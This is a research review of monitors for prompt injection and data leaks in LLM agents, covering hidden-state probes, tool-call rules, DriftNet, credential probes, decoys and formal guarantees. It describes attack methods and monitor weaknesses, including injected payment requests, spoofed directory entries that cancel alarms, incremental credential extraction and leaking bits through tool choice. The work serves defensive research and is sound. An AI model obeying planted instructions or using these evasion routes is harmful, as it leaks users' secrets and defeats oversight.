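A probe can learn anything that separates its positive examples from its negative ones. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) gave an early warning about this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They studied a web agent that works from screenshots, drew a banner with planted instructions onto a web page, and trained a probe on the model's hidden states. The probe distinguished pages with the banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998.

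They then replaced the instructions with other content, keeping the banner's position and colour, and scored the new pages with the same probe.

| Content of the banner | Banner against clean pages | Attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

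The probe failed to distinguish the attack from gibberish. It was somewhat better at distinguishing the attack from harmless instructions, so it may have detected part of the attack's meaning. Twenty test runs and five different harmless instructions are too few to determine how much.

For injections in text, the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier using only four numbers about each step scored 1.000. This is weaker evidence against the probe than the scores suggest, because one of the four numbers was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, which is zero for every clean page by construction. A monitor watching a real agent couldn't calculate this number because it has no clean version to compare with.

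Dong and colleagues answered this warning by pointing to the size of their data. With more training examples, a probe's scores on unfamiliar attacks came closer to its scores on training data, which suggests that it relied less on peculiarities of the training set. But the probe could still rely on a shortcut that works in both the training and test data.

### Seven numbers and no model

Kale and Vishwanath found such a shortcut. They repeated Dong and colleagues' procedure on six open models, with about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each, and also trained a classifier that never used the model's hidden states. It used seven numbers:

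- the step number;
- the number of messages so far;
- the number of tool results so far;
- whether the latest message is a tool result;
- the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool result and all tool results together.

A classifier using only these seven numbers had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The negative examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs, and AgentDojo plants its attacks at predictable points, usually making a tool result longer. A classifier can therefore do well by recognizing when an attack is likely.

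To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath compared different texts at the same moment of the same task. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the agent opens the file. They prepared five versions of what it reads:

- **Real attack:** a message in the bill, signed with the user's name, tells the agent to send money to an attacker.
- **Plain-text attack:** the bill contains the same request without the formatting around it.
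- **Clean twin:** the bill contains nothing unusual.
- **Harmless look-alike:** the formatted message is there, but it only announces that a meeting has moved to Friday.
- **Harmless instruction:** a sentence asks a human reader to do something ordinary, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe would flag the two attacks and none of the harmless texts. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes in familiar applications. They also responded to the injection itself, ranking a real attack above its clean twin with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven numbers. But most clean twins still scored high enough to trigger an alarm.

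An experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests why probes flag harmless instructions. They compared the probe's scores with how strongly the model agreed with each of 128 statements about its situation. For two of the Qwen models, the best match was a statement that a tool result contained a directive about how to respond. The general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection was never the best match. This is only a correlation, but if the probe responds to directives, it may also flag a supplier's "please confirm by Friday".

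### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath address this by changing the training data. They add matched negatives, harmless examples that resemble the attacks except that they lack the malicious request. Some of these, called clean twins, train the probe to ignore the moment in the conversation, while others, called look-alikes, train it to ignore the formatting. They also add plain-text attacks as positive examples, so that formatting alone doesn't signal an attack.

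The table shows medians over the six models. The first four rows use the default threshold of 0.5. The last row counts only attacks that fooled the agent and uses a stricter threshold that flags 1% of normal tool results in the training applications.

| Share flagged | Usual training, familiar applications | Matched negatives, familiar | Usual training, new applications | Matched negatives, new |
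|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |

The new data accounts for most of the drop in false alarms but much less of the improvement from 79% to 95%. Kale and Vishwanath also fitted the probe differently, and that method reached 91% on the old data. These percentages are based on 48 to 163 successful attacks per model, and the difference from the usual probe was statistically clear for only three of the six models.

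In new applications, the probe with matched negatives still raises few false alarms, but it misses many plain-text attacks at the default threshold. If a company sets the threshold to flag 1% of the new application's own normal tool results, the usual probe catches 87% of the attacks that fool the agent, compared with 74% for the probe with matched negatives. The shortcut does less harm at this strict threshold because most clean twins score below it.

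Look-alikes help mainly with the format they imitate. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. A company would need look-alikes for each format it expects, and an attacker can invent new formats.

### Is the hidden state needed?

A much simpler filter, which counted words and pairs of words in the latest tool result and had no access to the model, did surprisingly well on the same test. When its training data included matched negatives, it flagged 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes in familiar applications. At the stricter threshold, it caught a median of 100% of the attacks that fooled the agent, compared with 95% for the improved probe.

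At the default threshold, the probe caught 96% of plain-text attacks in familiar applications, and the filter caught 85%. The probe's threshold also carried over better to new applications, where the probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the filter caught 38%. When the thresholds were based on the new application's own traffic, however, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%. AgentDojo repeats the same attack wordings and, within most applications, the same attacker account, which probably makes word counts look more useful than they would be against varied attacks. Even so, a company should compare a probe with a text filter before assuming that it needs the hidden states.

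Companies often use a probe as a fast first filter and send whatever it flags to a slower language model, so each false alarm adds a second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated the number of second checks for a million tool results, 1% of them containing attacks. At the default threshold, the usual probe would trigger 315,000 checks in familiar applications and the improved one 74,000. At one second per check, those would take about 88 hours and 21 hours.

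The difference almost disappears at the stricter threshold, with 20,000 checks for the usual probe and 21,000 for the improved one. But AgentDojo's normal data contains few harmless instructions, while an office mailbox contains many. If a tenth of normal tool results contained a harmless instruction, the estimates at the stricter threshold would rise to 33,000 for the usual probe and 32,000 for the improved one. At the default threshold, they would rise to 374,000 and 102,000.

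### Probes in commercial products

Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath, who cite the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Tool outputs are the right place to look for instructions planted in a supplier's email, but not for attacks like SearchLeak that arrive as the user's own message.

When Anthropic released the earlier Opus 5, the company's Boris Cherny described the probes as one of three layers of defence. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that attacks almost never succeed when the probes work together with the model's training and a feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His claim doesn't show how much the probes contribute by themselves. The model has also become harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based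 prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a separate test 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

Google has published more detail about its own probes, but these detect users asking for help with cyberattacks rather than prompt injection (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Google has used the paper's findings to deploy such probes in Gemini. The probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. In tests, one such combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

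A linear probe that averages over every token missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a brief request has little effect on the average of a very long text. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected uses the highest score from any window of ten tokens, and missed 3%. It still missed 42% of requests that another model had disguised as stories. Google's results don't measure injection detection, but an agent's context also grows long. Dong and colleagues limited the context to 32,000 tokens, while Google's long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000.

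### Hostile text without a leak, and a leak without hostile text

Even a perfect injection probe would detect only that an agent had read hostile text, which is one of the four events a leak monitor might look for and does not always lead to a leak. In Dong and colleagues' data, GLM-5.2 encountered an attack in 39,800 runs and followed it in 0.4% of them, so a perfect probe would raise an alarm in about 250 runs for every one in which the attack worked. Some of the successful attacks would reveal nothing confidential, since AgentDojo's attacks also include changing a password or recommending a particular hotel.

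Confidential data can also leak without an injection. For example, an agent can mention "the $42 million sale" in a reply to an honest supplier. Training the probe on better examples of attacks wouldn't help it catch this leak, because the correct label would still be "no injection".

The probe can also fail to raise an alarm just before an attack succeeds. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's hostile email, opens the board memo as instructed, and then sends the price. When it writes the final email, its latest tool result is the memo, which contains no attack, so the correct label at that moment is negative. Software could keep a record of the earlier alarm, as the three-turn intervention partly does. Dong and colleagues also tried labelling every moment after an attack appeared as positive, but this made the probes for Qwen3-8B less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.874 to 0.932 on the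 unfamiliar test sets.

They also trained a probe to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed, which is closer to what a company wants to know. Its AUROC was even lower, at 0.825 to 0.891. The probe reads the model's hidden state before the model has written a tool call. The model then picks its words partly at random, so the same score can come before either a refusal or a leak. Probes that detect credential use or tool choice have labels closer to the agent's actions.

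## Does a model's choice of tool reveal that secrets are about to leave?

An injection probe estimates whether an agent has read hostile text. The agent's tool calls are closer to the leak, because most leaked data leaves through them. A monitor can look for warning signs in the log of calls, which requires no access to the model, or in the model's hidden states around the moment it chooses a tool.

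### Rules about the order of calls

The simplest warning sign is an agent reading something private and then contacting an outside service. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an agent that reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. The agent has permission for both calls, so checking each one separately would allow them, but a rule about their order denies the workflow.

Such a rule would also block harmless messages, as would switching off outbound tools once the assistant opens the memo. Tool names can't distinguish these messages from leaks. The log lists `read_file` followed by `send_email` whether the assistant gives the price to the bank or leaks it to the supplier.

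More detailed rules can refer to the calls' arguments and results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks each proposed call against such rules before the call runs. For example, a shop's customer-service agent may open an order only after it has identified the customer and the shop's records show that the order is theirs. If a call breaks a rule, the model has to write a different call. In simulated shop and airline tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. Compliance here covers only the written rules, so someone still has to anticipate each kind of leak.

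*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five general rules that require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data out, or changes a setting. On recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of runs without an attack. AgentDojo gives the user no chance to approve anything after the first request, so in practice the rules flagged every use of a risky tool. They might distinguish attacks from normal runs better on logs that contain approvals.

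A narrower rule raises an alarm only if the agent emails someone who hasn't appeared as a contact, participant or sender in an earlier tool result. In office tasks, this reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% of harmless runs, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 42.5% to 39.2%. The office tasks included only 46 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across 1,376 runs from many models.

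An attacker can defeat the simple version of this rule by planting one line that looks like a directory entry for their own address. In the office runs, this cancelled 99% of the alarms. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept an address only if it came from a lookup the agent made. The planted line no longer cancelled any alarms, and detection stayed the same. The new rule still depends on the directory being trustworthy. It also wouldn't stop the assistant from mentioning the price to the supplier, because the supplier is a genuine contact.

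### DriftNet

Researchers can train a classifier on logs instead of writing rules. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes one that decides whether an agent followed an injection and labels each step as benign, the point of injection, hijacked, or an injection the agent resisted. The classifier converts each step's tool name, arguments, result and written reasoning into a vector. It adds four numbers that describe any email addresses and links in the arguments, including whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and domains. A small transformer with fewer than 2 million trainable parameters then processes the whole sequence of steps.

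DriftNet was trained and tested on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs of 3 to 11 steps each. On 1,722 test runs with new task templates, it caught 763 of 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.983. It raised no alarms on the 218 runs where the agent resisted an injection, and flagged six of the 204 harmless runs designed to look suspicious.

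The table compares DriftNet with a simple classifier that uses six features of a run, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords.

| What the agent did after the injection | Runs | Simple classifier caught | DriftNet caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served the attacker from then on | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| Obeyed for one or two steps, then recovered | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Continued the user's task and obeyed later | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

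DriftNet's advantage is largest when one or two bad steps are hidden in an otherwise normal run. Eleven of its 12 misses involved internal actions, such as freezing a bank card, that sent nothing to an unfamiliar address. Eleven of the 12 misses also scored below 0.12, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have caught them. In nine of the misses, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, which suggests errors in the data.

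Llama 3.3 70B generated all the runs, and the names of the invented people and companies in a run predict with 86.9% accuracy whether it was attacked. DriftNet's input includes those names, so it could be using them to detect attacks, although they can't explain how it locates the exact step where an attack began. Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test DriftNet on real agents or against attackers who know about it.

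Only 134 of the 775 attacks were meant to steal data, and DriftNet caught 98.5% of those. Like an injection probe, DriftNet isn't designed to catch leaks that happen without an attack.

### Wrong tools and risky tools

A log shows a call only once the model has written it. The model's hidden states might provide an earlier warning, or show that the model was making a mistake. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to recognize calls with the wrong tool or arguments. Each classifier uses the last layer's hidden states at the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket, so it can run before the software carries out the call.

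The classifier was most accurate on GPT-OSS-20B, at 86.4%, but it found only 53% of that model's incorrect calls. Running the model three times and checking whether its calls agreed found 79% of them and was 95% accurate overall, but took much more computation. The paper reports a detection rate of 86% for the classifier, but that figure also averages in the correct calls.

The tasks were calculations, such as loan payments and body mass index, and involved no secrets. An incorrect call is also not the same as a leak. When an agent answers the supplier, `send_email` is the right tool and the supplier's address is the right recipient, even if the message leaks the price.

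In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to predict whether an agent's next step requires a tool and how risky the call will be. They first converted the model's hidden states into sparse features, a long list of numbers with only a few active at a time, because these are easier to inspect. One probe predicted the need for a tool with 75.3% accuracy on GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% on Gemma 3 27B.

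The risk probe's accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma, only slightly better than always answering "low", which would have scored 88.8% and 86.7% because most calls in the test were low-risk. Its macro-F1, which gives the low, medium and high categories equal weight, was only 0.64 and 0.62. More usefully, the probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

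High-risk calls include logging in, running dangerous commands and sending messages out, so the risk probe is more relevant to leaks than a probe for wrong tools. However, Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using keywords, so an email to the bank and an email to the supplier would get the same level, whatever they revealed. Once the model has written the tool's name, ordinary software could look up its risk level, so the probe's main advantage is an earlier warning. The probe transferred less well to a second benchmark than the tool-need probe did.

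### A direction that controls whether to call a tool

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what controls a model's decision to call a tool by changing its hidden states. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", so that Qwen3-8B called a tool for the first request and answered the second in text. They averaged, across the pairs, the difference between the two hidden states at layer 24, just before the model's first output token.

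Adding this average difference, a single vector, made the model start a tool call on every held-out request it had previously answered in text. Subtracting it stopped every call. The same direction, rescaled, also controlled calls to an email tool in all 100 test pairs. In longer customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting the original vector stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it caused calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Random vectors of the same size changed almost nothing. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in seven models.

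This is strong evidence that the vector affects whether the model calls any tool, but the study didn't test which tool the model picks or what it puts in the arguments. A company could subtract the vector after its assistant reads a confidential memo, but that would stop only roughly a third of outbound calls, while ordinary software can block all of them.

### A graph of which call fed which

Tracing a secret requires knowing how calls depend on one another. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, looked for this information in hidden states. They represented a run as a graph with one node per call. An edge from call *i* to call *j* means the output of *i* supplied an argument of *j*. For example, if one call returns a customer's ID and a later call uses that ID to find an order, an edge connects them.

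This resembles the data-flow graph of an ordinary program. Suppose the assistant reads the memo, looks up the bank's address and emails the bank the price. The email has one edge from the memo and another from the address lookup. A taint tracker could follow the edges from the memo and give the memo's label to everything it reaches. If the model's hidden states contained a reliable version of this graph, a monitor could trace confidential data without labelling the entire context.

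Sun and Kazakov ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The 105 usable runs contained 1,129 pairs of an earlier and a later call, 286 of them connected by an edge. For each pair, they gave a linear probe the hidden states from just after the model had written each call, averaged over seven layers. They tested the probe only on runs it hadn't been trained on.

In customer-service runs, the agent usually finds the customer, opens an order and then changes it, so the positions of two calls are already a good indication of whether they are connected. The table compares the probe with classifiers that don't use the hidden states.

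| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position of the two calls | 0.792 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Hidden states | 0.869 |

The probe scores 0.0775 higher than position, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.032 to 0.127. The hidden states therefore contain some information about dependencies, but the order of the calls is enough to achieve most of the probe's success above guessing. The probe's advantage was larger for indirect links, where one call feeds another through calls in between (0.986, compared with 0.823 for position). The advantage disappeared on a benchmark where the model plans all its calls at once.

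A useful dependency graph should record that a price went into an email, whether the price was $42 million or $38 million. To test this, Sun and Kazakov replaced an ID in a tool's result with another ID and let the agent continue. The probe's graph hardly changed, with an effect size of 0.06 standard deviations. When they emptied a tool's result, which forced the agent to change its plan, the effect was 0.87. This suggests that the probe tracks the structure of the run rather than particular values. The first result is weak by itself because only 32 of the 120 altered IDs were needed by a later call. But a second benchmark, which replayed fixed runs, showed a similar contrast, with effects of 0.02 and 0.70.

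They also tested whether the model acts on this information. They took 80 pairs of runs that began with the same tools but differed in one edge, and copied the hidden state at the earlier call from one run into the other. At layer 57, the probe's score at a later call moved slightly towards the other run's graph in 87.5% of pairs. The model's next call never changed, nor did Llama 3.3 70B's. Information about the edge carries forward inside the model, but there is no evidence that it controls what the agent does.

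### Why the graph isn't a taint tracker

The training labels came from a text search, which links two calls with an edge if any string of at least four characters in the first call's output also appears in the second call's arguments. Software can reproduce those labels exactly by running the same search on the log, without a probe. The probe would be worth using if it could find dependencies that the search misses, but the training labels mark those as having no edge.

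The search works well for customer and order IDs, but it would link almost any two pieces of office writing. For example, the memo and a harmless email about a million screws both contain "million". A stricter version counted only matching ID fields, and the probe scored 0.947 on those labels. But a price in the middle of a memo isn't in an ID field, so a similar probe for the email assistant would need different training labels.

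Sun and Kazakov say the edges in their graph exclude values the model has transformed and calls it makes because of an earlier result without reusing any of that result. The second exclusion covers implicit flows. If the assistant opens the large-account brochure because of the price in the memo, a graph of copied values would connect the request to the supplier's email, which contains the address, and not to the memo. The graph would therefore miss the leak, even though it would be correct by its own definition.

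The probe also makes too many errors for this job. At an AUROC of 0.869, a true edge scores below a false one about 13% of the time. If the probe misses one edge, everything after it could lose the confidential label, whereas a taint tracker copies the label at every step it covers.

### Detecting access to credentials

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, come closer to detecting the use of a secret. They studied agents whose context contains credentials, such as passwords and API keys, alongside untrusted text. Their prototype combines a probe, decoy credentials and a running estimate of how much has leaked.

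The probe examines hidden states at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. It uses this position because the model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the credential can't reflect a request that comes later. At each layer in the last quarter of the model, the software measures how far the hidden state is from those of 500 harmless prompts. A small network turns these distances into a score.

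On Qwen 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Searching the model's output for the credential scored 0.73, and comparing meanings scored 0.90. The probe also worked when attackers asked for the credential in Base64 or another encoding, none of which appeared in its training data. It runs before the model writes the encoded text, so the encoding can't hide the credential.

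This was a controlled test in which the software had the locations of the credentials. The probe learned to separate harmless prompts from prompts that sought credentials, so it may partly detect the request rather than the model's use of the secret. In a separate test, the probe caught 88% of attacks, compared with 60% for an input filter. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same prompts would be more informative, since simple word counts did surprisingly well compared with injection probes.

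Decoy credentials, or honeytokens, provide more direct evidence. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send one, so its appearance in an answer is a strong sign of theft. If the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the scanner misses a decoy. With one real key, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, this is about 79%. The chance falls to zero if something in the context shows the attacker which key is real. Decoys also suit passwords better than prices, because a false sale price in the context could end up in the assistant's note to the finance director.

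### Adding up small leaks

An attacker might extract a credential one character at a time, so that each answer looks harmless. The third part of the prototype therefore scores every answer and adds up the scores over the conversation. A trained network compares each answer with the real secret and 16 alternatives. The more clearly the answer matches the real secret, the higher the score, up to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. When the total reaches a limit, set here to 10 bits, the software blocks the answer.

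Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a little data. The running total caught 90% of these conversations and blocked no harmless ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, caught 12%, and a text search caught none. With only 50 conversations, the running total's true catch rate for similar ones could be from about 79% to 96%.

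The score estimates a lower bound on the leaked information, so a conversation that stays within the budget may still have leaked more than the budget allows. At 4.1 bits per turn, the total can't reach 10 bits in fewer than three turns, and most of the attacks that got through were in conversations that ended early. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

The prototype doesn't check tool-call arguments for credentials, which is its most serious gap for agents. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe structural blind spot because many agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. The prototype would check an answer that shows a password to the user, but not an email or web request that sends the same password to an attacker. They recommend applying the decoy checks and leakage scores to arguments before each call runs, but they haven't tested this.

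### How much a choice of tool can carry

Even if a monitor checks every argument, an agent can still leak information through its choice of tool. Like a choice among web addresses, a choice among *k* tools can carry up to log₂ *k* bits, the limit that *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) gives for such channels. If an agent has eight tools and an outsider can see which one it uses, each choice can leak up to 3 bits, even if the arguments are always the same.

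Encoding a 16-digit number in a sequence of choices among eight tools takes 18 choices. The number has 10¹⁶ possible values. Seventeen choices allow only 8¹⁷, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁵, different sequences, while 18 allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. For a payment card number, 17 would be enough, because the checksum determines the last digit and leaves only 10¹⁵ possibilities. The sale price has only 64 possible values, so two choices would be enough.

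These figures are upper limits because they assume that the agent makes every choice as the attacker intends and that the attacker sees all the choices in order. If the tools run inside the company and leave no trace outside, an outsider learns nothing from the agent's choice of tool.

*AgenticOS* (2026) points out that designers can narrow such channels but not eliminate them. It suggests limiting the rate of requests, among other measures. If an outsider could see at most five choices among eight tools, those choices could carry no more than 15 bits. That is far too few to encode a card number, but more than twice the number needed to encode the sale price.

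## What guarantees can signals from inside the model give?

Of the signals described so far, GIF has a computer-checked proof, Sightline has a target miss rate, and most probes have only a test score. A company deciding whether to let an assistant's email go to a supplier needs to know which of these assurances would still hold for an email unlike any in the tests.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a rule that holds on all runs. One such rule is noninterference, under which changing a confidential sale price, for example, never changes what the supplier can observe. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves a version of noninterference for every program in its small language, including agents that write and run code. Because language models pick words partly at random, this version compares the probabilities of outputs. It doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program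 finishes.

GIF, which measures how strongly small changes to a passage affect the next token, gives **a bound near one prompt**. Its theorem assumes that the model is almost linear close to that prompt. If *d* is the change to the passage's embeddings, **h** the hidden state and **J** its rate of change, there must be numbers *r* > 0 and *K* such that

‖**h**(*x* + *d*) − **h**(*x*) − **J***d*‖ ≤ *K*‖*d*‖² whenever ‖*d*‖ ≤ *r*.

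The theorem doesn't give values for *r* or *K*, so we can't tell from it alone which other prices it covers. Štorek and colleagues show that with 2 + 4/(ε√η) random directions, the software's estimate of the score has a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − η. 38 directions are enough for an error of at most 50% with 95% confidence.

Conformal calibration gives **an average miss rate on data like the calibration data**. Sightline uses it to decide which labels to remove. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check the arguments of tool calls. The paper's software scores each argument by how much more it resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request, and allows the argument if the score is low enough.

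Such a rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a company has only one, so its own miss rate may be higher. Xu and colleagues therefore tried a stricter threshold that keeps the miss rate within 1% for at least 90% of calibration sets. With the stricter threshold, Sightline removed 33.7–58.0% of unnecessary labels, down from 43.9–65.6%.

The other methods have **a measured detection rate but no bound**. This includes methods whose scores look like stronger guarantees. NeuroTaint's judge model returns a confidence between 0 and 1, but Cai and colleagues warn that this is the judge's own estimate, not a calibrated probability. Chauhan and Revankar give their leakage score in bits, but write that a hard limit on leakage would need a cautious upper estimate or a separate, verified mechanism.

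| Method | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the memo from the assistant | all runs | nothing else the assistant reads depends on the price |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | all runs | correct labels; an agent written in its language |
| FIDES | all runs, but not for leaks through the choice of calls | correct labels and policy; honest tools; a check at every exit |
| GIF | near one prompt | small changes; a model that is almost linear nearby |
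| Attention theorem behind Sightline | near one prompt | small changes; no layers that bypass attention |
| Sightline's threshold | average miss rate | new calls from the same population as the calibration calls |
| Argument thresholds of Rahman and colleagues | average miss rate | the same, with enough examples of each type of argument |
| Probes for injections, credentials or tool choice | measured rate | real cases that resemble the test cases |
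| Leakage score of Chauhan and Revankar | measured rate | a trained estimator that doesn't score too low |
| NeuroTaint | measured rate | a judge that correctly predicts what the agent would have done |
| DriftNet | measured rate | real runs that resemble synthetic ones |

### What an average can hide

A system can meet a limit on its average error rate even if its most dangerous errors are more frequent. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, about 12% of tool-call arguments were targets, such as the recipient of an email or payment. If a company limits harmful changes to 1% of all arguments, attackers could still change up to 1%/0.12, or about 8%, of the targets. Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each type of argument.

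A separate guarantee for each type of data requires enough examples of that type. With *n* examples, the lowest error limit that calibration can support is 1/(*n* + 1). The calibration sets contained at most 22 credentials, so the limit for credentials could not go below 1/23, or about 4.3%. Grouping credentials with targets and commands allowed a limit of 1%, but that limit applies to the group as a whole, and most of the errors could still fall on credentials.

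The rate also depends on how often attacks occur. If attackers try to change 1% of recipients and half of those changes get through, the overall rate is 0.5%, well within a 1% limit. A company that fears a targeted attack needs to know the 50% figure. Rahman and colleagues can limit that rate by calibrating on attacked examples alone.

Their guarantee concerns integrity, so it wouldn't stop all three leaks in the sale example. It excludes leaks through low-risk arguments such as the body of an email, which they expect to reflect outside text. An email that mentions "the $42 million sale" could therefore satisfy every limit. The guarantee also excludes the choice of tool and the order of calls.

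### Why a probe can't establish noninterference

A probe computes its score from a single run, but noninterference is defined by comparing runs with different confidential data. If the price is $42 million, a probe might detect from the hidden state that the assistant is about to open the large-account brochure, but this doesn't show that the assistant would have opened a different brochure if the price were $38 million. Blocking everything the assistant sends after opening the memo would enforce noninterference from one run, but that rule doesn't need a probe.

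Rahman and colleagues connect the two ideas by letting their error limit go to zero. The software then blocks every tool-call argument that the detector flags, a guarantee they call "detector-relative noninterference". It doesn't cover anything the detector fails to flag, which still goes out.

A probe can also detect information that has little to do with the model's next action. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo's office tasks. The model made an unsafe tool call in 141 attacked runs and stayed safe in 99, and another 40 runs contained no attack. Sinha trained a probe to separate the unsafe runs from all the others, but it mostly learned to recognize an attack. Its AUROC was 1.000 for distinguishing safe attacked runs from runs with no attack, and only 0.629 for distinguishing unsafe attacked runs from safe ones.

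A probe trained only on attacked runs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.853 for predicting unsafe calls before the model made them. A classifier that read only the visible text scored 0.855. Probes can therefore predict some harmful actions if their training examples isolate the difference between safe and unsafe calls, but this result doesn't show that the prediction requires hidden states. Sinha also describes a study by Fomin and colleagues in which a signal that separated constructed examples perfectly did not fire in any of 342 cases where the model went on to act unsafely.

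A probe can also make the opposite error and miss information that the model uses. Suppose the supplier's email assigns a red brochure to either large or small deals. One number in the hidden state, *a*, is 1 if the price exceeds $40 million and −1 otherwise. Another, *b*, is 1 if the red brochure is for large deals and −1 if it is for small ones. The assistant opens the red brochure when *ab* = 1. If all four combinations are equally common, every linear probe on *a* and *b* has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for predicting that choice, although the two numbers determine it completely. A low score from one probe therefore can't rule out a flow, since a probe at a later layer, or one that can multiply *a* and *b*, might still predict the choice.

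Even a monitor that read the model's internal state perfectly would not detect a tool that leaks data after the model calls it, as postmark-mcp did.

### The case for a bounded error

Defenders of internal signals can reply that label systems also rest on assumptions. A theorem about all runs gives no protection if nobody labels the board memo, or if a tool sends data through a channel that the software doesn't check. They can also argue that a small, known error rate may be preferable to a rule that makes the assistant unusable. Štorek and colleagues argue that noninterference is too strong a target for LLM agents.

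The reply is right that these systems reduce how many tasks agents complete. Using a single label for the whole context cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed almost in half, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss. The proof behind such a system doesn't protect a company that switches the system off.

It is less convincing about the assumptions, because they fail in different ways. A company can inspect its labels, list its tools and correct mistakes, and the supplier can't change the memo's label by writing an email. An average miss rate depends on future emails, some of which the supplier writes. But labels can fail too. If 1% of confidential files lack labels, a label system can miss every leak from those files, and an agent that reads widely will eventually open some of them.

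A bound on the monitor's error rate is most useful against accidental leaks, such as an assistant mentioning a confidential sale in a reply about summer orders. This is because next month's replies will probably resemble last month's, and nobody is trying to make them differ.

### A million calls and ten steps

Suppose an agent makes a million outbound calls, 100 of which leak confidential data, and a detector catches 95% of the leaks with a false-positive rate of 1%.

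| | Calls | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless calls | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A person would need about 168 hours to check all 10,094 alarms at one minute each. The detector would still be useful as a first filter, because about 99% of all calls would not need a slower check.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could raise only 95 false ones, or about one in every 10,500 harmless calls. Confirming a rate that low would take a large test. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* harmless examples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Chauhan and Revankar measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Even if a detector raised none in a test of that size, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million calls.

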